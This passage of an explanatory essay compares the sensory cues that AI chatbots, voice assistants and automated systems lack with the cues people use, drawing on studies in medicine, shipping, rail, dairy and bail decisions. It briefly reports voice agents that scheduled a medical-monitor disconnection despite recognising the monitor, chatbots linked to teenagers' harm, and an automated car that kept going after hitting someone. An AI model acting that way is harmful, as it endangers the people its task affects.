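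Doctors check the AI's work in Utah's prescribing pilot in three stages (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). They approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review decisions after the fact up to the 500th patient, and then check a weekly sample. These reviews should reveal whether the AI makes poor use of the information it has. They are less likely to reveal that information is missing if the doctors see only what the patient submitted, because the doctors would lack it too.

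The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla Health from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm from the AI's output. This gives the company a reason to look for problems that its own data don't show. It could invite a random sample of patients to see a dermatologist in person soon after the AI decides. If the dermatologist would have prescribed something different, the company could ask what they saw or felt that the patient hadn't reported.

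## What do chatbots and voice assistants miss about the person they are talking to?

A chatbot receives the words a person types and little else about them. Someone sitting across a desk would also notice a shaky voice, a long pause, tears, slurred speech or the smell of alcohol. They could see roughly how old the person is and whether anyone else is in the room, such as a partner who keeps answering for them. They might also see whether a man with chest pain then picks up his coat or goes back to bed. A voice assistant has a microphone, so if its software ignores a trembling voice, that cue is unused rather than missing.

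Silence is especially hard to interpret in text. In *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026), two experts rated typed conversations between medical chatbots and members of the public. When a chatbot failed to respond, one rater assumed a technical fault and the other saw hostility. A chatbot has the same difficulty when its user goes quiet, because the user could be thinking, crying or asleep.

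A chatbot lacks some facts that the user knows and could type, such as when a pain started. It also lacks cues that users don't notice, don't think to report or would rather hide. Suppose someone at a party asks a chatbot whether they are fit to drive home. The chatbot can learn how much they have drunk by asking. A friend at the party could also see them sway, which they may be too drunk to notice.

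### The Oxford trial of medical chatbots

A randomised trial at the University of Oxford measured what happens when users decide which facts to pass on (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, preprint 2025, *Nature Medicine* 2026). The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each of them up to two of ten written scenarios to act out, such as a 20-year-old student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema.

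Participants had to choose one of five next steps, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and name the medical conditions behind their choice. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three chatbots or to join a control group, whose members used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group gave 600 responses.

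Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right next step for each. Four other doctors listed the conditions worth considering, and an answer counted as correct if it named any one of them. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with the full scenario names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
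| Model mentions a relevant condition while chatting with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer includes a relevant condition | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |
| Model with the full scenario picks the right next step | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant picks the right next step | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% |

People who used a chatbot were no better than the control group at choosing a next step, and they were worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high.

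What users left out explains only part of the gap. Averaged over the three models, the rate of identifying a correct condition fell from about 95% with the full scenario to about 69% in conversation, and then to less than 35% in users' final answers. So about 26 percentage points were lost before the model made a suggestion, and at least 34 were lost afterwards, when users didn't adopt a correct suggestion already on their screen. Missing facts can't account for all of the first loss, because the models also misread some messages, but they may have contributed to the second, since a model with only some of the facts is more likely to suggest wrong conditions alongside the right one. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34% of these were correct.

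Bean and colleagues also read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the relevant information. Seven of these users mentioned more symptoms later, and the other nine added nothing. One person with the gallstones scenario never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

A single missing fact could change GPT-4o's advice. Two users described the same student's terrible headache, stiff neck and sensitivity to light in very similar messages, but only one said the headache had come on suddenly, which is a warning sign of bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o told that user to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Friends who were with the student at the cinema would have seen the headache start suddenly.

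The participants were not ill and had every relevant fact in writing, so the trial measures how well people pass on facts. It can't show what a chatbot misses by not seeing a patient. Real patients might describe a pain better because they can feel it, or worse because they are frightened. The models date from 2024, and newer ones have more medical knowledge, but the tested models could already name a relevant condition 95% of the time, so lack of knowledge wasn't the main problem.

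Developers who test with simulated patients could easily overlook all this. When the researchers had a language model play the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. Its scores on individual scenarios also did not predict which ones real people would find difficult.

### Can the chatbot ask?

A doctor would have asked the student when the headache started. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) cites older studies, which estimate that the patient's account alone provides the basis for 75–80% of diagnoses. If that is roughly right, a chatbot that asks good questions can do without much of what a doctor learns by looking and touching.

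Breda and colleagues tested whether a chatbot diagnoses people more accurately when it asks them for more information. They randomly assigned 13,917 users of Google's Fitbit app who wanted to discuss their own symptoms to one of five versions of a chatbot. One version let the user lead the conversation, and the other four asked questions before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. The versions that asked were about 28% more accurate on average. It made no clear difference whether they used the standard questions from medical training or chose their own. The accuracy figures are based on the 1,228 people who reported a diagnosis from a clinician, and people who see a clinician may differ from those who don't.

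The chatbot's diagnoses were also more accurate than those of doctors who read the same transcripts. However, these doctors could not see the patient or ask their own questions, so the comparison leaves out what they would have learned in a consultation.

People don't seem to mind when a chatbot asks them questions. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), 130 participants compared a chatbot designed to seek context with its underlying model, and rated the context-seeking chatbot more helpful and more efficient.

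Many models don't ask for clarification unless developers make them. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, questions with more than one possible meaning, such as "Who played Annie?", a role that several actresses have had. Most models recognised well over half of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge whether they were ambiguous. But when asked to answer the questions, even the models most inclined to ask for clarification did so only about 5% of the time, and they asked less often if they were also given background text. This resembles the behaviour of the voice agents that identified a beeping medical monitor and scheduled the disconnection anyway. Su and Cardie suspect that training rewards models for giving answers that look helpful and not for admitting that they need more information.

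Newer models can also stop asking for information too soon. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026), 32 models worked through 20 difficult blood cancer cases and had to request each piece of information separately. They obtained about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the last, which contained the genetic results needed to choose a treatment. Models that obtained more information were more accurate, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68%. More recent models tended to do better, so this weakness may shrink.

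People might also tell a chatbot things they are too embarrassed to tell a doctor, which would give it information the doctor lacks. This is plausible, but neither the Oxford trial nor the Fitbit study tested it by comparing what people told a chatbot with what they told a clinician. One Oxford participant apparently withheld information from the chatbot to check its suggestions against that information later.

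### Judging suicide risk

Asking users is less dependable when they have a reason to hide the answer. Someone who is thinking about suicide may deny it, and a calm message doesn't show that its author is crying. The evidence suggests that words are often more informative than sound, so a system that can hear the user may not do much better.

*Acoustic and Machine Learning Methods for Speech-Based Suicide Risk Assessment* (2025), a review, describes a model of suicide risk whose area under the curve was 0.62 when it used only the sound of people's voices. Adding their words raised it to 0.72, and adding video raised it to 0.74. In another study, adding words raised the area from 0.79 to 0.92. *Speech-based identification of suicide risk in patients with MDD* (MDD is major depression) cites similar figures from two separate groups of people, 0.77 for transcripts and about 0.62 for sound.

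The figure of 0.77 comes from answers to questions about suicide in a clinical interview. Someone chatting about homework may never mention the subject. The largest improvement in the review came from combining the sound of the voice with facts about the patient, including previous suicide attempts, hopelessness and access to firearms, which raised accuracy from 66.2% to 94.4%. A person or a chatbot can ask about facts that a microphone can't detect, such as whether someone owns a gun.

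Voice cues are also easy to misread. Depression by itself can slow and flatten speech, so a model may struggle to tell which depressed patients are at risk of suicide. *A Machine Learning-Based Case–Control Study on Suicide Risk Identification* warns that background noise, tiredness or illness could also mislead a model. The review *Speech Emotion Recognition in Mental Health* reports that the link between voice and risk differs between men and women.

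That review also describes a model with 81% balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on high-risk and low-risk people. Suppose a phone service used such a model, with 81% accuracy for each group, and 1 in 200 callers was at high risk. Out of 10,000 callers, the model would flag about 40 of the 50 at high risk, along with about 1,890 who were not. The service could ask everyone flagged a gentle question, but it could not send an ambulance to each of them.

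A person in the room would also make mistakes. In *Social Signal Bench* (Ravi, Bargum et al., 2026), trained raters marked signs of stress, hesitation and other states in recorded conversations. Their agreement about stress was only 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A parent or friend has an advantage over these raters because they know how the person normally behaves.

Harm from real conversations is harder to trace to a missing cue. *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users* (Panzer, 2026) notes that OpenAI faced seven lawsuits over psychological harm in 2025, and The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls out age prediction to apply teen safeguards in ChatGPT* mentions teenagers who became dangerously dependent on chatbots, including some who died. Someone who lived with these teenagers might have noticed that they had stopped eating or sleeping. But if a user's messages already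 described the danger, the chatbot had the information and failed to recognise it or act on it. Determining whether the chatbot lacked a cue or missed one it had would require the full conversation and evidence of what people nearby could see.

### Guessing a user's age

In January 2026, OpenAI began using proxies to predict whether each ChatGPT account belongs to someone under 18, as it explained in *Our approach to age prediction*. According to The Decoder, the signals include the times of day when someone uses ChatGPT, how long the account has existed and the age the user gave at signup. If the system classifies the user as a minor, it blocks content including graphic violence, sexual roleplay and depictions of self-harm.

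An adult can look like a teenager by these measures, and vice versa. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that some adults have ended up in teen mode. They can get out by verifying their age, which may mean giving an outside company an official ID or a selfie video. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* warns that the prediction can also change, so an account may move from the adult version to the teen one.

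These complaints show that errors happen but not how often. Even a fairly accurate system would make many. Suppose 10% of a million accounts belong to teenagers and the system is right 90% of the time for both teenagers and adults. It would correctly flag 90,000 teenagers and wrongly flag 90,000 adults, so half of the people in teen mode would be adults. It would also leave 10,000 teenagers with the adult version.

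An adult mistaken for a teenager loses some time and privacy, while a vulnerable teenager mistaken for an adult may receive content that does serious harm, so it makes sense to accept more errors of the first kind. But a stricter threshold can't fix every case, because the system makes its prediction about an account. A 13-year-old who borrows a parent's laptop may appear to be 45, even though anyone in the room would see a child.

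### Would a camera help?

A camera could show a chatbot the user's face and who is sitting next to them, but the model would still have to interpret the video. *Modeling Dynamic Social Vision Highlights Gaps Between Deep Learning and Humans* (Garcia, McMahon and colleagues, 2025), a Johns Hopkins University study, compared people with more than 350 models. At least ten people rated each of 250 three-second clips on features such as how close two people were, whether they were communicating and how positive the mood was.

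The researchers recorded each model's internal activity as it processed a clip, and fitted a formula to predict people's average ratings from that activity. They then tested the formula on 50 new clips. Popular Science's *AI still can’t beat humans at reading social cues* describes the researchers as asking the models questions similar to the ones people answered, but they didn't ask the models any questions.

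Image models best predicted physical layout, such as the distance between people, while language models given only captions, not the video, best predicted social ratings. The people who wrote the captions had already picked out what mattered in each scene.

The result is weaker evidence about current chatbots than the headline implies. The study tested 348 image models, which received seven still frames per clip, but only eight video models. Some of the models were years old, and none were the newest from OpenAI or Anthropic. The study also treats people's average rating as the right answer, although people can agree about a stranger's mood and still be wrong.

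*FriendBench* (Girard, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) avoided that last problem by asking a factual question, whether two people in a conversation had met before. It used 20-second clips of 96 pairs discussing a light-hearted question. The study tested people and 26 model set-ups, including Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Muse Spark 1.1 on both sound and video, and Claude Opus 4.8 on text only. The table shows how often each was right, where guessing would score 50%.

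| Information provided | Average person | Majority vote of people | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 49.9% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Sound | 56.3% | 63.5% | 66.7% |
| Sound and video | 60.9% | 71.9% | 66.7% |

Nobody could reliably tell from the transcript whether a pair knew each other, partly because the researchers had chosen a topic that revealed little. Adding sound helped both people and the best model, but adding video helped only people. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 66.7% to 57.3% when video was added. The best model's scores were statistically indistinguishable from the majority vote in all three tests, but it leaned heavily towards answering "stranger". With video, it recognised 92% of the strangers and only 42% of the pairs who knew each other.

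Training may fix some of this. In *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception*, Garcia and Isik (2025) tested how well newer video models predict which social scenes people consider similar. People's own judgements are inconsistent, which limits the score a model can reach. Before any extra training, the best vision model reached about 58% of that limit, and a language model given captions reached 63%. After training on about 24,000 human judgements, a model called V-JEPA 2 reached 81%. Ravi and colleagues found that small models trained on their labelled conversations beat much larger general-purpose models at recognising social signals on video. In both studies, training on human judgements improved models that already received the picture.

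## What do workers notice that instruments do not record?

Industrial workers were losing sensory channels to computers long before modern AI. In the 1980s, the social psychologist Shoshana Zuboff studied pulp mills that had moved their operators from the machinery to control rooms with computer screens. A 1988 Los Angeles Times review of her book *In the Age of the Smart Machine* describes five years of research that also covered office work.

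Zuboff describes mill operators who had worked partly by touch, smell and sound. One man could judge how moist a roll of pulp was by slapping it. Another judged the paper coming off a drying roller by how the static electricity around the machine affected his hair. A boiler operator used to listen to the boiler and watch the colour of the fire, but had only numbers in the control room. The operator now found the boiler frightening and wanted to be closer to it.

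*I wouldn't bank on IT*, another review of the book, reports that operators were unsure what the symbols on their screens meant or what pressing a button did. They used closed-circuit television to watch the floors they had once walked, and they built mental pictures of the plant. One engineer explained that an operator had to connect a dash on the screen with a room full of pulp, 25 feet square and 24 feet high. Someone who had worked in that room could do this from memory, but a recruit who had only seen the dash would find it harder.

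These accounts describe the cues operators lost, but not whether the mills ran worse without them. Instruments can measure temperature and moisture more precisely than a hand can, so some of the lost cues may have been redundant. Skilled workers who monitor automated plants have also described a "sixth sense" for what the instruments are about to show, but they may remember the hunches that came true better than the ones that didn't. The same may be true of nurses who recall worrying about a patient who later collapsed.

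### Drone pilots who can't hear the engine

Drones allow a rough comparison, because a pilot on the ground does much the same job as one in a cockpit, but with fewer cues. A ground pilot can't hear hail on the fuselage, smell a fire on board, feel turbulence or notice ice building up. According to UNSW's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft* (2019), pilots who fly a drone beyond their line of sight watch video from its cameras but don't usually get live sound.

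McCarley and Wickens note in *Human Factors Implications of UAVs in the National Airspace* that US military drones have had several times the accident rate of crewed aircraft. Missing cues probably explain only part of the difference. Drones also depend on a radio link that can lag or fail, and the military may accept more risk when nobody is on board.

Williams (2004) analysed military drone accidents for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Human factors contributed to between 21% and 68% of accidents, depending on the type of aircraft, and for most types mechanical or electrical failure was a more common cause. These shares don't isolate the effect of missing sensory cues, because human factors include confusing controls and poor procedures, which may have nothing to do with hearing or touch. Some mechanical failures also might not have ended in a crash if the pilot had heard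 or felt the fault early enough.

A crash near Nogales, Arizona, in April 2006 shows how a missing sound can matter. The console controlling a US border patrol drone froze, and the pilot switched to a second one. A lever on the second console was set to cut off the fuel, so the engine stopped. The pilot could tell that the drone was losing height, but not why. Anyone on board would have heard the engine stop. A distinctive engine-failure alarm on the ground could have given the pilot the same information without a microphone on the drone.

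The FAA has also tested whether sound helps drone pilots notice failures. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that pilots with sound responded better to engine failures but no better to failures in heading control, although the researchers had expected sound to help with failures in general. A company deciding whether to send sound to its pilots would therefore need to test the benefit for each type of failure.

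### Ship sense on shore

Mariners call their feel for how a vessel is responding to the sea "ship sense". It draws on the heaving, pitching and vibration of the ship, the look of the waves, and the sounds of the wind, the hull and the engine. In rough weather, it helps them choose a course and speed that suit the waves, but an operator on shore can't feel the ship's motion.

There is little direct evidence of what happens when operators lose these cues. *From desk to field* describes trials for MUNIN, a project on unmanned ships, in which four master mariners and a ship engineer worked through scenarios as remote operators. The trials revealed weaknesses in the system that could reduce operators' situational awareness. Test scenarios with five people can't show how often a remotely operated ship would have an accident.

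In *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, Porathe expects one operator to oversee several ships on ocean crossings and to intervene so rarely that the operator loses skills and ship sense. The first remote operators can draw on years at sea when they interpret a display. If companies later hire people who have never worked on a ship, those people will learn less from the same display.

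Better workstations can restore some of what operators lose. Ocean Autonomy Cluster's *Situation awareness by design* reports on a Norwegian workstation with a panoramic display, sound that appears to come from the right direction, feedback through several senses and simpler controls. Together, these features substantially improved operators' awareness and reduced their mental load. But this result doesn't make clear how much the sound alone helped or how the workstation affects safety at sea.

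### Must a ship be able to hear?

Rule 5 of the international collision regulations requires every vessel to keep a proper look-out "by sight and hearing as well as by all available means". Hearing matters most in fog, when ships sound their horns at regular intervals. Under Rule 19, a crew that hears a fog signal apparently ahead must slow the ship to the minimum speed at which it can hold its course, unless they have established that there is no risk of collision. Radar detects most large vessels in fog, but it can miss a small wooden or plastic boat, which must also make some kind of sound signal.

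In May 2026, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* for cargo ships that software or people on shore can operate. The code keeps the collision regulations in force, so the duty to listen remains, but its own provision on awareness doesn't name any of the senses. That provision calls for a navigation system to maintain "adequate situational awareness" and to monitor all information necessary for safe navigation. The code also allows remote operators to keep watch from shore and national authorities to treat a remote centre as an extension of the bridge.

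The case for requiring microphones is stronger than the case for relying on good radar and cameras alone, because the code also preserves the navigation rules in SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety. Those rules already address a similar problem on fully enclosed bridges, where an officer may not hear a horn outside. The ship normally needs a system that lets the officer hear sound signals and tell where they come from. An unmanned ship could send the same sound to an operator on shore. It is less clear whether software that detects a horn would count as a look-out by hearing, since the drafters of Rule 5 had people in mind.

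The code replaces some other senses with measurements. A ship's stability system should continuously measure how far and how sharply the ship moves, raise an alert when the motion passes a set limit, and be able to suggest a change of speed or course. This covers part of ship sense, but a mariner might also notice an unusual motion that is still within the limits. The code specifies fire detection in every space with a fire risk, and a separate means of confirming the fire, in place of a crew member who smells smoke and goes to look.

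The code, which is voluntary for now, has the overall aim of providing the level of safety people expect of a conventional ship. Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026) reports that the IMO plans to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030, which would take effect in January 2032. Regulators therefore have several years to decide whether awareness without hearing is adequate.

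### Who checks the milk?

Dairy rules have become less specific about who must check milk and which sense they must use. Earlier British rules required the milker to inspect the appearance of each animal's milk. EU Regulation 853/2004 instead requires a check for "organoleptic or physico-chemical abnormalities", meaning anything wrong that a person could see, smell or taste, or that a test could measure. The milker can do this, or the farm can use "a method achieving similar results". A milking robot doesn't need to look at the milk as a person would, and can rely on measurements such as the milk's electrical conductivity.

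The regulation doesn't give a figure for how often a milker notices bad milk, so "similar" is open to interpretation. For the closely related task of detecting udder infections with visible symptoms, Hogeveen, Kamphuis and colleagues (2010) argued in *Sensors and Clinical Mastitis* that a system should detect at least 80% of cases and clear at least 99% of healthy milkings.

Even a system that meets this standard would raise many false alerts. Suppose a robot milks 60 cows an average of two and a half times a day, and 1 in 1,000 milkings comes from an infected cow. The robot would raise about 10 false alerts a week and detect a real case roughly every eight days. A farmer who keeps checking cows that turn out to be healthy may start to ignore the alerts.

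Hogeveen and colleagues accepted a delay of up to 48 hours in detecting a sick cow. That may be soon enough to treat her, but it would be too late to keep her milk out of the tank, and the regulation forbids using abnormal milk for human consumption. A milker who sees clots in the first few squirts can keep the milk out straight away. So a robot could be as good as a milker at finding sick cows and still fail to meet the legal requirement.

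### What must a driverless train match?

European law gives railway companies more than one way to show that a driverless train is safe enough. Tagiew and Balaji (2025), in *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains*, explain that a company can compare a new system with an existing one that has an acceptable safety record, such as a human driver. The two must have "similar functions and interfaces", but not identical ones. Experts agree that a colour camera is similar to the human eye, so a camera system needs only a fairly simple comparison with drivers for each function. If a system's sensors aren't similar to a driver's senses, the company must show at least the same level of safety another way, such as by explicitly estimating the risk.

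Such comparisons require data on how well drivers perform, and a German federal research centre funded two linked projects to provide it. One of them, ATO-Risk, dealt with how much risk an automated train may pose. Its report estimated how often drivers fail to detect obstacles, using a theoretical method that Tagiew and Balaji describe as the least realistic available.

ATO-Sense studied train drivers' perception. *Funktionale Anforderungen an Sensorik und Logik einer ATO-Einheit* (Milius, Cogan and colleagues, 2025) lists the tasks in Deutsche Bahn's operating rules and the senses drivers use for each. Drivers need hearing to talk to signallers, notice alarms and monitor the sound of the train. They feel braking and acceleration through their sense of balance, and experienced drivers can judge from vibration how well the wheels grip the rails. German law limits how much hearing loss drivers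 may have, much as the US standard does for truck drivers, and excludes anyone with an abnormality of the inner ear's balance organ.

The researchers then left out smell and taste by agreement with the client, and decided to test only sight because about 69% of drivers' tasks involved it. They also set aside some diagnostic tasks, including detecting fire, smoke and derailments, partly because they expected automation to take over only some of this work. Each decision was reasonable for a project with limited time, but together they excluded the tasks in which smell and touch probably matter most. A train with no staff on board would still need a way to do those tasks, such as a smoke detector, an electronic nose or a vibration sensor.

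The researchers were also influenced by accident reports when choosing what to test. They reviewed German investigations from 2014 to 2020 and found driver errors in 12 of 33 train collisions but in only one of 24 derailments. Most of the errors involved signals, which drivers see. However, accident reports leave out the accidents that drivers prevent, such as when a driver feels a jolt, stops and finds a broken rail.

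In the main experiments, 43 qualified drivers in two simulators sounded the horn whenever they saw a cube on or near the track. The cubes were 90 or 180 centimetres wide, had high or low contrast with the background, and appeared about 800 metres ahead. Size affected reaction times at least twice as much as contrast did. Developers can compare a camera system with the 711 recorded reactions, but these probably overstate how well drivers normally perform, because the participants knew that cubes would appear. Milius and colleagues cite road research in which drivers recognised unexpected objects at half the distance of expected ones.

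Train drivers' actual safety record sets a much lower standard. Tagiew and Balaji cite accident data from an unnamed European region, where drivers could avoid about 28% of collisions in good visibility and only 12% in all conditions. A fast train often needs more distance to stop than the driver can see ahead, so even a driver who watched the track perfectly would prevent only some collisions.

A train driver may hear or feel a collision. *Aufprall- und Überfahrerkennung im automatisierten Schienenverkehr* (2025) describes the detection of impacts and run-overs as an important addition to the sensors that monitor a train's surroundings. Without it, an automated train could spot obstacles as well as a human driver and still keep going after hitting someone, much as the Cruise car did in San Francisco.

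### Same sense, same result or same safety?

The table compares what each rule treats as equivalent to a person, and how a system could comply and still miss something important.

| Rule | What the system has to match | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 5 of the collision regulations | The senses of sight and hearing | A horn that the microphones pick up but the software ignores |
| IMO code for autonomous ships | The safety of a conventional ship | A rare danger that hardly affects the overall accident rate |
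| EU milk rule | The result of the milker's check | Anything else the milker would notice, such as a limp |
| EU railway approval | Similar functions and interfaces, or else the same level of safety | A cue used in a task that nobody listed |

A rule that names a sense is the easiest to enforce, because an inspector can check whether a ship has microphones. But it can exclude a system that is safer for other reasons, as the hearing rule for truck drivers may exclude a careful deaf driver. A rule about results avoids this problem but requires a good measure of what people achieve, which neither the milk rule nor the railway projects fully provide.

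A standard based on overall safety lets a company make up for a missing sensory channel with strengths elsewhere, which makes sense if the aim is to reduce total harm. But the people who benefit may not be the ones who face the added risk. An autonomous ship with constant radar monitoring might meet the standard by having fewer collisions with other freighters, yet be more dangerous than a crewed ship to a kayaker in fog whose whistle it can't detect.

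## Do the extra cues people use make their decisions better?

Extra cues often don't improve people's decisions, and sometimes make them worse. An expert who has met a patient or a defendant has seen and heard things that a formula lacks, yet a formula using a handful of recorded facts usually predicts at least as well. This is the strongest objection to worrying about missing channels, because a system may lose little by lacking cues that people use badly.

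### Meehl's formulas and the broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl made this objection famous in 1954 with his book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. In clinical prediction, an expert considers the facts about a person and forms a judgement, while in statistical prediction a formula combines the facts by fixed rules. Meehl found about 20 studies that compared the two, and the experts hardly ever predicted better than the formulas.

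Later research found much the same. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled studies of health and human behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and experts in only 6% to 16%. The philosophers Bishop and Trout conclude that experts who make high-stakes judgements should often ignore most of the evidence in front of them.

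However, these studies mainly compare ways of combining information, so they are weaker evidence on whether a cue is worth collecting. In one early study, a formula was far better than the hospital's staff at predicting how psychiatric patients would respond to shock therapy. Some of its inputs were vague impressions of the kind psychiatrists form when they talk to patients, so the formula still depended on people to notice those cues, even though it was better at weighing them.

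Meehl also described a case where an expert should overrule the formula. Suppose a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but the expert knows that he has just broken his leg. The formula has no input for the broken leg, which is easy to confirm and means he almost certainly won't go. According to the encyclopedia article *Paul Meehl*, Meehl thought mental health professionals rarely have information this clear and so should rarely overrule a good formula.

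He also argued that if experts were good at spotting broken legs, they would be more accurate than formulas overall, and they aren't. Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013), in *Belief in the unstructured interview*, point out that this treats all errors as equally important. Suppose the invented robotaxi without microphones makes one mistake in 10,000 crossings. Over the same crossings, a human driver always hears the siren but makes five mistakes by slowing down for no reason at green lights. The robotaxi is more accurate, but its one mistake could kill someone, while each of the driver's mistakes causes a delay of a few seconds.

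### An interview that made predictions worse

Dana and colleagues nevertheless doubt that interviewers are good at finding broken legs, and they tested whether an interview can do harm. In their first experiment, 76 students each interviewed another student for 20 minutes and then predicted that student's average grade for one semester. The researchers also gave the interviewers the student's average grade from earlier semesters and told them it was the best statistical predictor. Most interviewers then predicted a second student's grade from background information alone.

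In a second experiment, 64 students watched recorded interviews instead of asking the questions themselves. The table shows how closely each type of prediction correlated with the actual grades, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

| Basis for the prediction | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier grades alone, with no human judgement | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| A person with background information only | 0.61 | 0.26 |
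| A person with background information and an interview | 0.31 | 0.28 |

In the first experiment, the interview roughly halved the correlation. One likely reason is what the researchers call "dilution", in which irrelevant details make people rely less on the information that matters. For example, an interviewer who knows that a student has always had average grades may predict better ones because the student seems organised and talks well.

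Another reason is that people can make sense of even random answers. In some interviews, the student secretly switched to random answers halfway through, choosing yes or no according to the first letters of the last two words in each question. The interviewers predicted no less accurately than after honest answers, and rated the interviews as just as informative. In the second experiment, the researchers told viewers that half the recordings contained random answers, but 19 of the 32 people who had watched such a recording still thought the answers were genuine.

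The experiments have weaknesses. The first used only five interviewees, with seven semester grades between them, so a few unusual students could have strongly influenced the result. In the second, where earlier grades were a poorer guide, the interview neither helped nor hurt. The interviewers were students with no professional training.

But professional interviewers don't always do better. In 1979, a new law required the University of Texas Medical School at Houston to admit 50 more applicants, whom it had already rejected largely because of their interviews. Dana and colleagues report that, a year after medical school, these students had done about as well as those the school had chosen first. The interviewers had spent a lot of time on an extra channel that gave them no useful information about these applicants.

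### What judges add to the record

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) examined bail decisions for 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. State law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would fail to appear in court. The researchers trained an algorithm to predict this from the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record. The judges also saw how defendants behaved and what they wore.

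Comparing the algorithm with the judges is difficult because nobody knows whether the jailed defendants would have come back to court. The paper gives the example of a gang tattoo. Suppose judges jail every young defendant who has one, and such defendants are more likely to miss court. The data then include outcomes only for young defendants without tattoos. An algorithm that can't see tattoos would seem to do well if it released all young defendants, but only because the researchers had assumed that those with tattoos would behave like the rest.

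Kleinberg and colleagues avoided part of this problem by using the differences between judges. Which judge hears a case depends mostly on who is working that day, so strict and lenient judges get similar defendants. The most lenient fifth of judges released about 83% of their defendants. The researchers knew what these released defendants had done afterward, so they could count how many missed court dates would have been prevented by jailing the ones the algorithm ranked as riskiest.

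The researchers compared the algorithm's result with what stricter judges achieved. The second most lenient fifth of judges jailed an extra 6.6% of all defendants compared with the most lenient fifth, and had 9.9% fewer missed court dates. The algorithm could have prevented 20.1% of missed court dates by jailing the same number of extra people. This comparison would be unfair if the most lenient judges were unusually good at assessing defendants, because the algorithm starts from their choices. The researchers checked for this and found no sign of it.

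This method can only estimate the effect of jailing more people. To estimate what would happen if the algorithm also released some defendants whom judges had jailed, the researchers assumed that these defendants would behave like released defendants with similar records. Under that assumption, the algorithm would reduce missed court dates by 24.7% without jailing more people than the judges did. The reduction would still be more than half as large in the worst case for the algorithm, where everyone whom the most lenient judges would jail is certain to miss court.

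The judges could have read the defendants well but weighed the records badly. To test this, Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second model to predict the judges' decisions from the record. It wasn't trained on who came back to court, so it amounted to a typical judge who never saw the defendant. If the judges had gained useful information in the courtroom, they should have done better than this model, but they did worse. By jailing an extra 6.6% of defendants, the judges prevented 9.9% of missed court dates. The model could have prevented 13.4% by jailing the same share.

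A model of many judges has an advantage over a single judge because averaging cancels out individual errors. So the researchers also built separate models of individual judges, and these outperformed the real judges too. They conclude that whatever judges add beyond the record is mostly noise. They found a similar pattern in data on felony defendants from 40 large urban counties.

This is strong evidence against relying on judges' impressions in general, but it doesn't show that every courtroom cue is useless. A judge's decisions differ from the model's because of mood and inconsistency as well as anything the judge noticed. A judge who correctly spots something decisive in one case out of 500, but is inconsistent in many of the others, would still look noisy on average. Detecting a little useful information in that noise takes a different method, such as the test by Alur and colleagues.

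At the same release rate, the algorithm would also have reduced arrests for murder, rape and robbery by an estimated 13%, although the researchers had trained it only to predict missed court dates. The judges were therefore not clearly accepting more missed court dates in exchange for less violence.

### Call screeners who overrode wrong scores

People did better at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there listen to reports of possible abuse or neglect and decide which ones a social worker should investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that uses administrative records to score each case from 1 to 20. The county later discovered that a technical fault had set some of the tool's inputs to zero, so staff had seen scores that were too low or too high.

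De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault as a natural experiment. Using data on 11,802 reports, they recalculated the scores and checked whether staff had treated cases with wrong scores differently. If staff had simply followed the tool, cases with the same displayed score would have had the same chance of being investigated.

Staff noticed many of the scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% for investigation when the correct score was higher, and about 30% when it was not. Among cases that the tool should have marked as the most serious, they sent about the same share for investigation whatever the displayed score.

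Staff were worse at noticing scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale. The tool marked the highest-risk cases for investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to leave one uninvestigated. They still investigated only 66% of the cases it marked, and 57% of those it had marked by mistake.

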